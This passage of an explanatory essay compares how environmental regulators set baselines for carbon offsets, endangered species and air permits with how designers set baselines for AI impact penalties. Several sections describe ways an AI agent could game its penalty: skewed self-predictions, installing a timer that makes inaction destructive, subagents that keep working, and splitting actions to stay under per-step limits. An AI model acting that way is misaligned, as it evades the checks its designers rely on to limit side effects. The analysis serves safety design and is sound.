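Outside auditors already checked the forest projects before they received credits. Reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor* reports that Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese reviewed 95 Verra projects that had significantly overclaimed, and argued in *Science* in 2025 that auditors can't save carbon offsets. Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reports that a trade body for auditors rejected an academic study that cast doubt on their checks. But even an honest auditor can confirm only that a developer followed the method, so an inflated baseline will pass if the method allows a convenient reference area.

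**Independent regional forecasts.** Under Verra's newer method, VM0048, independent data providers set the baseline instead of project developers. They calculate average past deforestation across a whole region and allocate it to particular areas according to risk. Pankhurst's *Fewer Credits, More Credibility* applied the method retrospectively to projects in Colombia. The new baselines were on average 80% more conservative than the old ones, and the predicted savings were close to those that comparison sites supported. The method has had little use so far. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) described its first credits as only about to be issued in April 2026.

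Taking the forecast away from the developer removes one source of bias, but the past can still be a poor guide to the future. Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks* compares average deforestation in 54 countries from 2007 to 2016 with deforestation from 2017 to 2022. Later deforestation was 23% of the earlier average in Uganda and 213% in Cameroon. If both countries had a baseline of 100 hectares, Uganda would earn credits for 77 hectares without doing anything new, while Cameroon would have to prevent the clearing of 113 hectares before earning any.

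Verra replied that perfect foresight is impossible, that it updates baselines every four to six years, and that over-crediting in one place cancels out under-crediting elsewhere. It also argued that most places with falling deforestation already have REDD programs, so the programs are partly responsible for the decline. The cancellation argument is the weakest, because it works only if places with low baselines take part as often as places with high ones. A project in Cameroon, where the baseline is low, would struggle to cover its costs and might never start. Even if the errors averaged zero across all 54 countries, they could still be large and favorable among those that join.

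**Comparison after the fact.** Credits could instead depend on what happened at matched sites during the project. *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits* (Rau, Holland and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 27 "placebo projects", areas of tropical forest similar to real projects but without any REDD+ activity. A good method should predict the deforestation that occurred there, because no project reduced it.

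The team pretended that each project had started in 2011 and tried to estimate deforestation over the next ten years. Three forecasting methods used only data from before 2011. The fourth method matched small plots using that data, but then measured what happened to them after 2011.

| Method | Average error (percentage points a year) | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the area's own past | 0.90 | 13% |
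| Forecast from the surrounding region | 0.88 | 50% |
| Forecast from matched plots ten years earlier | 0.77 | 51% |
| Matched plots measured after the start | 0.48 | 85% |

All three forecasts were too low on average, whereas the developers' forecasts had been too high. This suggests that forecasting from past data need not exaggerate the threat to a forest when the forecaster has no credits to sell. It doesn't prove that developers inflated their forecasts, because the two sets covered different places and partly different years. The after-the-fact estimates were slightly too high, which would still produce some excess credits. Three of the researchers have roles in a charity that develops a crediting method of this kind.

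Measuring afterwards has its own drawbacks. Developers can't tell investors in advance how many credits a project will earn, and someone could deliberately damage the comparison forests to make the project look better. *Avoiding over-crediting of forestry carbon offsets under the new global carbon market* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends regularly updated matched baselines for the new United Nations market.

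In 2025 the supervisory body for the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism adopted a standard that requires baselines to be set below business as usual and lowered further over time. The margin between the two can offset the error if the business-as-usual forecast is somewhat too high.

A margin doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, however, and it takes a larger share of credits from honest developers. Suppose the rule takes 10% off every forecast. The developer who predicted 1,000 hectares now has a baseline of 900 and, with 300 hectares cleared, earns credits for 600 hectares after saving only 100. An honest developer who predicted 400 hectares has a baseline of 360 and earns credits for 60 after saving the same 100. The margin therefore costs the honest developer two fifths of their credits, compared with a seventh for the one who exaggerated. This makes a margin more useful alongside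 an independent forecast than in place of one.

### An agent that predicts its own baseline

An AI agent outside a simulation needs a world model, a learned set of predictions about what follows from each action. If the agent is subject to an impact penalty, this model may also supply the baseline. The agent's position is then similar to that of the Bureau of Land Management, because it isn't penalized for any damage its model predicts would happen anyway.

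In the water tank example from the first section, a small error in the predicted leak can greatly reduce the penalty. The tank actually leaks 2 units an hour, and the agent draws 1. If the model predicts a leak of 2.5 units, half of the agent's draw is counted as leakage. Over ten hours, the stepwise penalty falls from 10β to 5β, and the inaction penalty from 55β to 27.5β. If the model predicts a leak of 3 units, both penalties are zero even when the agent draws its usual amount.

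The opposite error brings back the incentive to interfere. In the future-task experiments, the agent assumed that the null action would change nothing wherever it had not yet tried it. Under this assumption, the tank's leak would count as the agent's effect, so the agent would have a reason to plug it. A designer who copied the Paris Agreement rule and lowered the leak forecast from 2 units to 1.8 as a precaution would create a weaker version of the same incentive.

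Whether an agent's predictions become biased in its favor depends on how the designer trains them. If one neural network both predicts the baseline and chooses actions, and training rewards it for the total score, training can push its predictions toward whatever lowers the penalty. A separate model trained only to predict accurately avoids that pressure.

Separate training doesn't remove the selection problem that the four experts described. Suppose an agent has 100 ways of doing a task, all of which would break a valuable object. For 3 of them, the model wrongly predicts that the object would have broken anyway. The model is right 97% of the time, but a planner that looks for the lowest penalty picks one of the three mistakes. A stronger planner searches more options and finds more of these errors. This follows from the formula, but none of the experiments with standard baselines measured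 it.

The remedies for forest carbon suggest a test in which the designer leaves the agent idle at random times, records what the model predicted for each idle period, and compares that with what happened. These periods work like placebo projects, because the designer can observe what happens without the agent. The test suits the stepwise baseline best, since a pause of an hour is enough to check a forecast of the same length. To check an inaction baseline covering a year, the designer would need a similar workplace that had gone a year without the agent. The test can't be used where leaving the agent idle is dangerous, as in a moving car.

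A company with many similar offices could place the agent in half of them and compare them with the rest. That would show whether the agent causes damage on average. It wouldn't give the penalty formula a number for each action, because the company can't tell from one office what would have happened to a particular file in another.

### Worlds in which everything changes

Even an excellent model doesn't solve the problem of environments that are very sensitive to small changes, such as the weather. In these chaotic systems, an agent may appear to have changed everything just by crossing a room.

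Armstrong and Levinstein recommended describing the world in coarse features so that trivial differences do not count. Lindner and colleagues argue that chaotic effects can also change coarse features, such as which days are rainy, and that a very capable agent might benefit from changing how it represents the world. The designer would then no longer control how coarse the features are. Lindner and colleagues also say that sensitivity to rare actions, such as firing a weapon, does little harm, because a penalty that blocks those actions does not interfere with normal work.

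*SafeLife 1.0* offers a partial answer by comparing two ranges of outcomes instead of two single states. Wainwright and Eckersley, who built this Game of Life test, wanted to score the side effects of an agent's whole episode on boards where some cells appear at random. They ran a copy of the original board for the same number of steps without the agent, then recorded the next 1,000 states. They also recorded 1,000 states of the real board after the agent had finished. For each type of cell α and each location x, they calculated the average density:

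ρ(x) = (number of recorded states with a cell of type α at x) / 1,000

A pattern that blinks on and off has a density of 0.5 in both sets, even if the agent shifted its timing. Comparing two single states could count every blinking cell as damage.

The deviation measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange one set of densities into the other. Moving one full cell by k squares adds tanh(k/5) to the distance, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and never exceeds 1. Adding or removing a cell contributes 1. A small displacement therefore counts as a small side effect, and two random regions with similar densities count as nearly the same.

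Even without an agent, two runs on a board with random cells still differ by about 10% of the average number of those cells. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many states. The method also needs a copy of the simulator and patterns that settle down or keep regrowing within the 1,000 steps. Wainwright and Eckersley used it only to score agents, because an agent trained on the same measure might learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

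Outside a simulator, comparing ranges of outcomes would at least distinguish a change in which day it rains from a change in how often there are hurricanes. But it would miss some effects people care about. If an agent's driving changes who is hurt in a city's accidents but not how many accidents there are, the averages show no effect.

### How much each baseline depends on prediction

The baselines differ in how far the prediction reaches and in whether it has to include people's decisions.

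| Baseline | What someone has to predict |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing |
| What the user authorized | Nothing |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | One idle step from a state that really occurred |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Two idle futures at every step, from nearly identical states |
| Inaction | Everything since the start, including how people would have acted around an idle agent |
| Never switched on | The same, plus what people would have done in place of the agent |
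| The user decides everything | Each choice the user would have made, and its results |

A steady error, such as the wrong leak rate, halves both the stepwise penalty and the inaction penalty, so a short forecast keeps errors from building up but doesn't protect against bias. Rollouts lengthen the forecast and so lose some of the protection against errors building up.

Baselines that include people's decisions are the hardest to get right, because people respond to prices, laws and one another. The Brazilian baselines and the coal forecast both got those decisions wrong. A designer with a poor model of the people around an agent therefore has a reason to prefer the stepwise baseline, or a plain list of authorized changes, even where the inaction baseline would be better in theory.

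## Can the actor change its own baseline?

Researchers can expose an inflated forecast by comparing it with what happens at similar sites. That check fails if an actor changes the world to make a baseline that favors it accurate. If an agent arranges for a vase to fall whenever it does nothing, a perfect simulator will correctly predict that inaction breaks the vase. Environmental regulators have encountered this kind of manipulation in several industries, often because companies and landowners knew in advance how officials would measure the baseline.

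### Making more waste in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit program for developing countries, a factory earned 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 it destroyed. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008.

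The baseline was the waste gas that the factory would have released without the destruction equipment, so the factory could raise its baseline by making more waste. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year and 200 tons of waste gas, a rate of 2%. Destroying the waste earns 2.34 million credits. If the managers let the rate rise to 3%, the factory earns 3.51 million credits. At a price of €10 and a cost of €1 per credit, the extra 100 tons of waste add about €10.5 million in profit.

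*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for destroying it. The campaign group EIA (2010) pointed out that refrigerant output at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits each year, although it had been lower or more variable before crediting began. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the crediting method.

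The rules contained safeguards. Regulators based most plants' baselines on the years 2001 to 2004, multiplying a plant's highest annual output in that period by its lowest waste rate or by 3%, whichever was lower (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). But the program became public in 2003, so managers still had a year or more to raise their baselines by producing more. Earlier work by Michael Wara found evidence that they did.

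Munnings and colleagues nevertheless concluded that 12 plants in China and Mexico probably had little net effect on emissions. The plants' baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so the plants also destroyed gas without earning credits for it, which nearly offset the excess credits. That result depends on how fast production would have grown without the program. Even if it holds, the incentive remained, because a plant below its limit could still earn more by making more waste.

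Russian plants took part in a separate program. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then increased gas production to unprecedented levels. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found no matching increase in useful products. At one plant, waste sulfur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of useful output before crediting to 16.9% afterwards. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* reports that Kollmuss said the data could not prove fraud.

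### Why regulators might pay anyway

Better information about the baseline may not solve the problem. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's article of the same name, Calel (2011) argues that a regulator might issue credits even to a plant it knows would not exist without them.

Suppose a company would build a plant only if it could sell credits. The plant would emit 100 tons, or 10 with destruction equipment that the company won't install without credits. The regulator would prefer no plant. But once the plant is running, refusing credits means 100 tons and issuing them means 10, so the regulator issues them. The company expects this and builds the plant. The crediting rules for HFC-23 excluded new plants, so in that case the argument applies mainly to how much existing plants choose to produce.

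Calel concluded that regulators must be able to commit to refusing credits, or else should pay for HFC-23 destruction through a separate fund. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* proposed making destruction a condition of running a plant, with help for developing countries to cover the added cost. The sixth version of the crediting rules instead lowered the maximum waste rate from 3% to 1%. Even a particularly advanced plant had only reduced its rate to 1.37%, so a plant under the new limit could no longer earn credits by raising its waste rate.

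### Clearing the forest before the woodpeckers arrive

The Endangered Species Act gave some landowners in North Carolina a reason to log their land before the act's restrictions applied. The act limits logging on private land where a protected species lives, but an owner may cut down trees that would suit the species while it is absent. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and keeping enough forest for a single colony meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000.

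In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990, controlling for the age and value of the timber. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171. They estimated that early cutting removed enough habitat for up to 76 colonies. When they counted only colonies within five miles, the estimate fell to 25, and the effect on cutting was not statistically significant. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it.

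The pattern seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then officials had roughly halved the area of old pine they required for each colony, and in 1995 they introduced Safe Harbor agreements. According to News From The States, surveyors count the woodpeckers when an owner joins, and the owner must maintain that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may remove their trees after giving 60 days' notice. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these changes helped.

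A fixed count removes the reason to keep new birds away, but an owner who cleared the land before joining would start from a low count. Early cutting also continued. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, who cut mature pines after federal officials told them woodpeckers were nearby.

### Choosing the busiest two years

Under the US Clean Air Act, an existing factory needs a permit, and often better pollution controls, if it makes a change that increases its emissions. A 1980 rule normally set the baseline at the factory's average emissions over the previous two years. In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency let factories choose any 24 consecutive months in the previous ten years as the baseline, and a different period for each pollutant. Power plants could look back five years.

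Suppose a factory emitted 1,000 tons a year during a boom eight years ago but has recently emitted 600. A renovation that raises its emissions to 950 tons counts as an increase of 350 tons under the old rule and as no increase under the new one.

A federal appeals court upheld the ten-year period in 2005 in *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw). The agency reasoned that under the old rule, a factory's baseline fell whenever a recession cut production, which discouraged efficiency improvements during slow periods. It also cited a study of nine industries that found business cycles of three to eight years and recommended using at least ten years of data.

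Newmont, a mining company, complained that using actual emissions as the baseline encouraged companies to keep polluting so they wouldn't lose the right to. The judges replied that companies needed to use that right for only 24 months in ten years. A longer look-back period therefore weakens the incentive to keep emissions high all the time, but a single two-year period of high emissions can then protect a high baseline for most of a decade.

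Opponents cited a study that found the rule would let 1,273 large sources in 12 states add nearly 1.4 million tons of emissions. The EPA objected that the study assumed, without showing, that these sources would return to their old levels. The rule excluded emissions that had been illegal at the time and lowered the baseline to reflect any stricter limits introduced since.

The judges did reject three other parts of the rule, including one that let a company keep no records if it saw no reasonable possibility of a significant increase. The EPA could not explain how it would check the company's judgment without records.

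### A baseline from the worst days

The South Coast air district, which lost the 2010 refinery case for using permitted emissions as the baseline, later used near-peak emissions for a project at two neighboring Tesoro refineries. As JD Supra explains, the district took two years of daily emissions, excluded the worst 2% of days, and used the highest remaining level as the baseline. It then compared that baseline with emissions on the refineries' peak days after the project.

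CEQA Developments' *Back to CEQA Basics* (2020) reports that an appeal court upheld the method by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the most polluted days do the most harm to people with asthma, and that the EPA uses the same cut-off for nitrogen dioxide. These emissions had also actually occurred, unlike the permitted maximum in the 2010 case. But according to Crowell & Moring, peak conditions had occurred on only 15 of the previous 760 days. The dissenting judge thought that an average would describe actual conditions better, and that a near-peak baseline made the project's added pollution look smaller.

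Suppose a project would raise emissions from 500 to 620 pounds on an average day and from 800 to 830 pounds on a near-peak day. The increase is 120 pounds if we compare average days, but 30 if we compare near-peak days. Residents can use the near-peak figures to judge how bad the worst days will be, but not how much more pollution they will breathe over a year.

A near-peak baseline is also easier to manipulate than an average, although the case was not about manipulation. A refinery could set a near-peak baseline by running hard for about 15 days in two years. If it emitted an extra 300 pounds on each of those days, its daily average over the two years would rise by only about 6 pounds.

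Perkins Coie's *How Much Leeway Does a Lead Agency Have* reports that the California Supreme Court declined to review the ruling but ordered it depublished, so later litigants can't rely on it as precedent.

### England's cut-off date

The most direct remedy is to take the baseline from before the actor had a reason to change it. In England, according to the government's guidance *Biodiversity net gain*, most developments must raise a site's biodiversity value at least 10% above its value before development. A developer could make this target easier to meet by clearing the site before anyone surveys it.

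The law therefore ignores such losses. Under the provision headed *Pre-development biodiversity value*, if activities on or after 30 January 2020 lowered the site's value without planning permission, the baseline is the value immediately before those activities. Suppose a meadow is worth 20 units and its owner clears it, leaving 4. The development must then reach 22 units, rather than the 4.4 it would need to reach without this rule.

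The date is earlier than the 2021 act that created the requirement, which took full effect only in 2024. Announcing a rule before its cut-off date can cause the damage the rule is meant to prevent. Lueck and Michael cite a 1999 case in which North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they usually did in a year.

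A developer could still have used planning permission for one project as a pretext to clear land for another. A companion provision, also headed *Pre-development biodiversity value*, addresses this. Since 25 August 2023, losses caused under a different planning permission don't lower the baseline either, if the development that permission allowed is unfinished or never began.

Hull City Council's *Biodiversity net gain* tells developers that they have nothing to gain by clearing land early. The planning authority has to prove only that the clearing reduced the land's value, not why somebody cleared it. But it needs evidence of what was there before, which may be hard to find if nobody surveyed the site. The guidance explains how the rule should work but doesn't show how often developers clear land without the authority noticing.

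### Making inaction harmful

An AI agent with a stepwise baseline could manipulate it by changing what happens when the agent does nothing. Consider again the archive agent that destroys ten of 1,000 records a day as a side effect of its work. Suppose it first installs a program that deletes the whole archive unless the agent resets a timer every day. From then on, if the agent did nothing for a day, every record would be lost.

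The next day, the agent resets the timer and destroys ten records. The baseline is an empty archive, so a deviation measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of zero for leaving 990 records. If the measure also counts gains, the penalty is 990β, and the agent could avoid it by letting the program delete everything. The baseline is faulty in the same way as in the example of the car on the winding road, except that the agent, rather than the road, creates the danger.

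Inaction rollouts would remove most of the advantage. When the agent installed the program, the rollout would simulate the agent doing nothing afterwards. The archive would disappear in that simulation, so the penalty would be close to 1,000β, about the same as for destroying all the records openly, ten at a time.

But a nine-day rollout would miss a timer set for ten days. Rollouts also don't help if the program was there before the penalty, as with the script that deletes logs every night. These problems follow from the formulas, but experiments are needed to find out how often training would lead an agent to find such a trick.

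### Helpers that keep working

If an agent launches a second agent, the second keeps working while the first takes the null action, so the stepwise baseline includes the second agent's work. Stuart Armstrong has written about such helpers, which he calls subagents.

Rollouts can penalize the first agent for launching a helper, but a helper that can adapt to new situations is harder to predict than a timer.

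The attainable utility penalty can miss a helper's growing power if the helper refuses the first agent's requests. Normally, a helper that acquires access to every account in a company also increases the first agent's abilities, since the first agent could ask it for access, and this raises the penalty.

A designer could define the null action as stopping everything the agent has started. The baseline would then leave out any further work by the agent's helpers, so the agent would be accountable for that work. This requires a reliable record of every program the agent or its helpers launched. It also brings back the problem of harmful inaction, because stopping a half-finished transfer between two databases could damage both.

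### A null action fixed by contract

A 2026 proposal from insurance research would settle the null action before the agent starts work. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes software that charges an agent for the risk of each action with outside effects, such as a payment or a database change. The charge, called a toll, is:

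c(a) = ρ(loss if the agent takes action a) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default a⁰)

Here ρ is a risk measure, which turns a range of possible losses into one number and can give extra weight to the worst ones. The safe default is the action that serves the same purpose with the least outside commitment. For example, the default is to save a draft instead of sending an email, and to prepare a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice.

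Suppose an agent wants to pay a $5,000 invoice that has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If ρ is a simple average, the risk of paying is $100. The risk of preparing the payment for approval is close to zero, so the toll is about $100. The software subtracts a cautious estimate of the toll from the agent's budget. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the software blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. Chen proves that if the estimates are high enough with a given probability, the total toll of the actions carried out stays within the budget with at least that probability.

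The contract specifies the default for each action in advance, so the operator (the company running the agent) can't look at the tolls and then pick the default that makes them smallest. US factories had more freedom under the look-back rule because they could choose their reference period after deciding what to build.

Chen's method also gives no credit for reducing risk, because it counts any negative toll as zero. An agent therefore can't earn a reward by creating a hazard and then removing it, as the chemical plants did.

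However, a contract can fix the default action without fixing that action's consequences. In the archive example, the default for deleting records might be to log the proposed deletion. If logging doesn't reset the timer, the default leads to the loss of the whole archive. Compared with that default, a single command that resets the timer and deletes ten records would appear to reduce the loss, so its toll would be zero.

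Installing the timer should incur its own penalty, but the size of that penalty depends on the contract's assumption about what the agent will do afterwards. If the assumption is that the agent will keep resetting the timer, the forecast shows no loss and the penalty is zero.

Chen acknowledges that the method doesn't automatically stop an operator from working through proxy agents, opening new sessions or relabeling actions. Chen's suggested remedies include treating everything under common control as one account and auditing how operators classify actions. The paper is theoretical, and Chen leaves the study of operators' strategies to companion work.

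### How easily an agent can change each baseline

The starting-state baseline is hard to manipulate once the record is stored outside the agent's control. The agent could still influence the baseline if a new record is taken at a restart, but the designer can avoid this, as England did, by using a record from before the agent had access.

The inaction baseline is about as resistant, as long as nobody resets its start date. In the world where the agent never acted, it never installed the timer or launched the helper, so all 1,000 records remain and every lost record counts as a side effect. The future-task method has the same protection when its reference agent follows the baseline policy from the start.

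The stepwise baseline is the easiest to manipulate, because each action changes the state from which the next baseline begins. Rollouts protect it only against hazards they can predict when the agent creates them.

Using a safe policy instead of inaction as the baseline has a similar weakness if the policy starts afresh at every step. If an agent has disabled a car's brakes, even the most careful driving from then on may end in a crash, so the baseline may include the crash. A list of authorized changes is harder to manipulate by changing the physical world, because the timer doesn't authorize the agent to delete records. But the agent may be able to influence the person who writes the list, for example by asking for broad permission in a long and confusing request.

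A designer who wants to keep the stepwise baseline could borrow another feature of England's rule. The rule restores only the losses caused by people's activities and accepts natural changes to the site. Similarly, the simulated null action would include a leaking tank or a worn-out machine but leave out hazards that the agent or its helpers had created, so the archive would remain intact in the baseline. The designer would need a log of what the agent had built and a model that could remove it from the simulation without removing things that people had come to depend on.

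## How should many small effects be added up?

A log of what an agent has built helps when one action creates a recognizable hazard, such as the timer in the archive. But many harms come from small actions that are harmful only in total, as when an agent draws a little water every hour or a hundred agents each delete a few files. A running total solves much of the problem when a single agent causes the loss. If many agents cause it together, though, comparing the world with and without any one of them may show no difference.

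### A limit on each step

Suppose the designer of the tank agent replaces the penalty with a hard limit: no action may lower the water by more than 1.5 units compared with doing nothing for that hour. The agent draws 1 unit an hour, so it never breaks the rule. But together with the leak, it empties the tank in about 33 hours, when the water would have lasted 50 without the agent.

The limit also depends on the length of a step. If the agent acts every ten minutes instead of every hour, the same rule lets it draw 9 units an hour, and the tank is empty in about nine hours. An agent that can divide its work finely enough can stay within any per-step limit.

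A proportional penalty doesn't have this weakness, because ten draws of 1 unit add up to the same penalty as one draw of 10. But changing the deviation measure can remove that advantage. If the measure squares each difference, one draw of 10 counts as 100 and ten draws of 1 count as 10, so the agent gains by splitting its work. If the measure ignores differences below some threshold, the ten small draws may count as nothing. The 2004 salmon opinion had this fault, since it let the Fisheries Service disregard any effect that was not appreciable.

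Relative reachability has a less obvious problem. Take a room with ten vases, each whole or broken, which gives 1,024 possible states. Breaking the first vase makes half of these unreachable, so the undiscounted measure rises by 1/2. Breaking the second removes half of what remains and adds 1/4. The kth broken vase adds:

1 / 2ᵏ

The tenth vase therefore adds about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare it. The measure registers every vase, as its designers intended, but each counts half as much as the one before. This follows from the formula; the gridworld test had only one vase, so it could not have shown the effect. Attainable utility with one auxiliary goal per vase would count every vase equally, but the designer would have to know in advance which objects to list.

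A lifetime budget limits the total directly. If the tank agent may draw 20 units in all, it works for 20 hours and stops with 40 units left in the tank. The leak drains those in another 20 hours, so the tank lasts 40 hours instead of 50. A budget doesn't control timing, so the agent could take all 20 units in the first minute and leave the vegetables dry that afternoon. The designer may need to limit the rate as well. If rain refills the tank, a yearly allowance makes more sense than a lifetime one, because the agent could draw a modest amount forever without lowering the level.

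### When removing one agent changes nothing

Now suppose two agents, A and B, each open a drain valve on a full tank that does not leak. Either valve alone would empty the tank by evening. If A had done nothing, B would still have emptied it, so A's impact measured against the inaction baseline is zero. B's impact is zero for the same reason, so neither agent receives a penalty even though together they emptied the tank.

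The same problem arises in law when two fires, each large enough to burn down a house, merge before they reach it. American courts have generally held that a person who negligently set one of the fires is liable, even though the other fire would have burned the house down anyway.

The stepwise baseline doesn't reliably help. If A opens its valve first, its penalty depends on how B behaves in the inaction rollout. If the rollout correctly predicts B's behavior, the tank ends up empty whether or not A acts, so A gets no penalty. If B also stays idle in the rollout, A is penalized for all 100 units. B gets no penalty in either case, because A's valve is already open when B opens its own. Better prediction makes the total penalty less accurate here, as it could with coal mines that would each replace the others' output.

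Adding up individual impacts can also overstate the total loss. If the two valves sit one behind the other on the same pipe, the tank drains only when both are open. Removing either agent would save all the water, so each has an impact of 100, and the two impacts add up to twice the loss.

### Joint removal and Shapley shares

One answer is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if none of the agents had acted. If neither A nor B had acted, the tank would be full, so their joint impact is 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference.

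Measuring a group's effect requires a rule for which agents belong in the group. Removing A, B and an idle third agent would also leave the tank full, but the third agent did not contribute to the loss. Parfit counted only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. That group is A and B in the example of the two drains.

Joint removal gives the loss for the group but not each member's part of it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among the members of a group. Let v(S) be the loss when only the agents in the set S act, and let n be the number of agents. Agent i's share is:

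φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out agent i. If the agents join one at a time, agent i's share is the loss it adds on joining, averaged over every possible order. With two redundant valves, A adds 100 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 50. B's share is also 50, and the two add up to the real loss of 100.

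The method also handles unequal contributions. If A's valve alone would drain 100 units and B's alone 40, A adds 100 when it goes first and 60 when it goes second, an average of 80. B adds 40 when it goes first and nothing when it goes second, an average of 20.

| Situation | A's impact alone | B's impact alone | Joint impact | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draws 30 units, B draws 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 and 20 |
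| Either valve empties the tank | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Both valves must be open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| A's valve drains 100, B's drains 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 80 and 20 |

Ordinary baselines work in the top row, where the effects add, but they can fail badly elsewhere. For example, if ten agents each break one of the ten vases, removing any one agent changes relative reachability by only 1/1,024. The ten separate impacts add up to about 0.01, while the joint impact is 0.999.

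In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two of the computer scientists behind the causal account of harm, proposed a different measure. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that agent's choice decide the outcome. With two redundant valves, closing valve B makes valve A decisive, so k is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. When both valves must be open, k is 0 and each agent is fully responsible. These degrees measure how close each agent came to deciding the outcome, and they needn't add up to the loss.

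Shapley shares take a lot of computation because each possible set of agents requires its own simulated world. Ten agents require 1,024 worlds, and thirty require more than a billion. Sampling some of the orders in which agents could be added gives an estimate, but every simulation still depends on predicting how the remaining agents would have behaved.

Dividing the penalty into shares also weakens the deterrent for each agent as the group grows. Suppose opening a redundant valve earns an agent 20 points, and the group shares a penalty of 1 point for each of the 100 units of water lost. With two agents, each share is 50 points, so neither gains by joining the other. If ten agents all open their valves, each loses 10 points and gains 20. This is acceptable if a point of reward really is worth a unit of water, because together they gain 200 points and lose 100. But designers often set the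 penalty weight as a rough deterrent, and a weight that restrains two agents may not restrain ten. Penalizing every agent for the whole loss would keep the deterrent constant, but it would count the same water ten times.

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, first released in 2024, Pulkit Rustagi and Sandhya Saisubramanian divided a joint penalty among robots whose tasks are independent but whose side effects combine. Each robot receives its own penalty, so it can plan separately. They tested the method in simulation and on mobile robots. The robots formed one cooperative team, which made it easier to agree on a split than it would be for agents belonging to rival companies. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, survey ways agents can fail together through miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Neither work compares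 the standard impact baselines in large groups of language-model agents.

### The American duty to study cumulative effects

US environmental reviewers faced both problems early. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write a single impact statement covering coal development across the Northern Great Plains. Xuereb (2026) recounts in *The Price of Speed* that the Supreme Court refused to require one because there was no proposal for a regional plan. But the Court accepted that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region.

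The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. This expressly included actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant". An agency approving one well, for example, therefore had to consider the existing wells and those likely to follow, including private wells it did not control.

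This duty required an agency to consider the total effect but not to keep it below any limit. An agency could find that the hundredth well would help dry up a river, publish that finding, and still approve the well.

In 2020, during President Trump's first term, the Council repealed the definition. It told agencies generally not to consider effects that were remote in time or place or resulted from a long causal chain. The Biden administration restored cumulative effects in 2022. After President Trump returned to office, the Council removed all its regulations for the act, effective April 11, 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Council gave agencies twelve months to revise their own procedures, and that several had rescinded or replaced theirs by July 2025.

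The act itself now requires agencies to study a proposal's reasonably foreseeable effects, but doesn't mention cumulative ones. Whether reviewers add up small effects therefore depends more on each agency's procedures and on what courts require.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

The Supreme Court addressed those demands in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages that covered the line's effects on wetlands, air quality and big game. The Board mentioned that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyze either effect because it had no authority over wells or refineries.

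A federal appeals court threw out the approval because those effects had been left out. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices, three others agreed only with the result, and Justice Gorsuch took no part.

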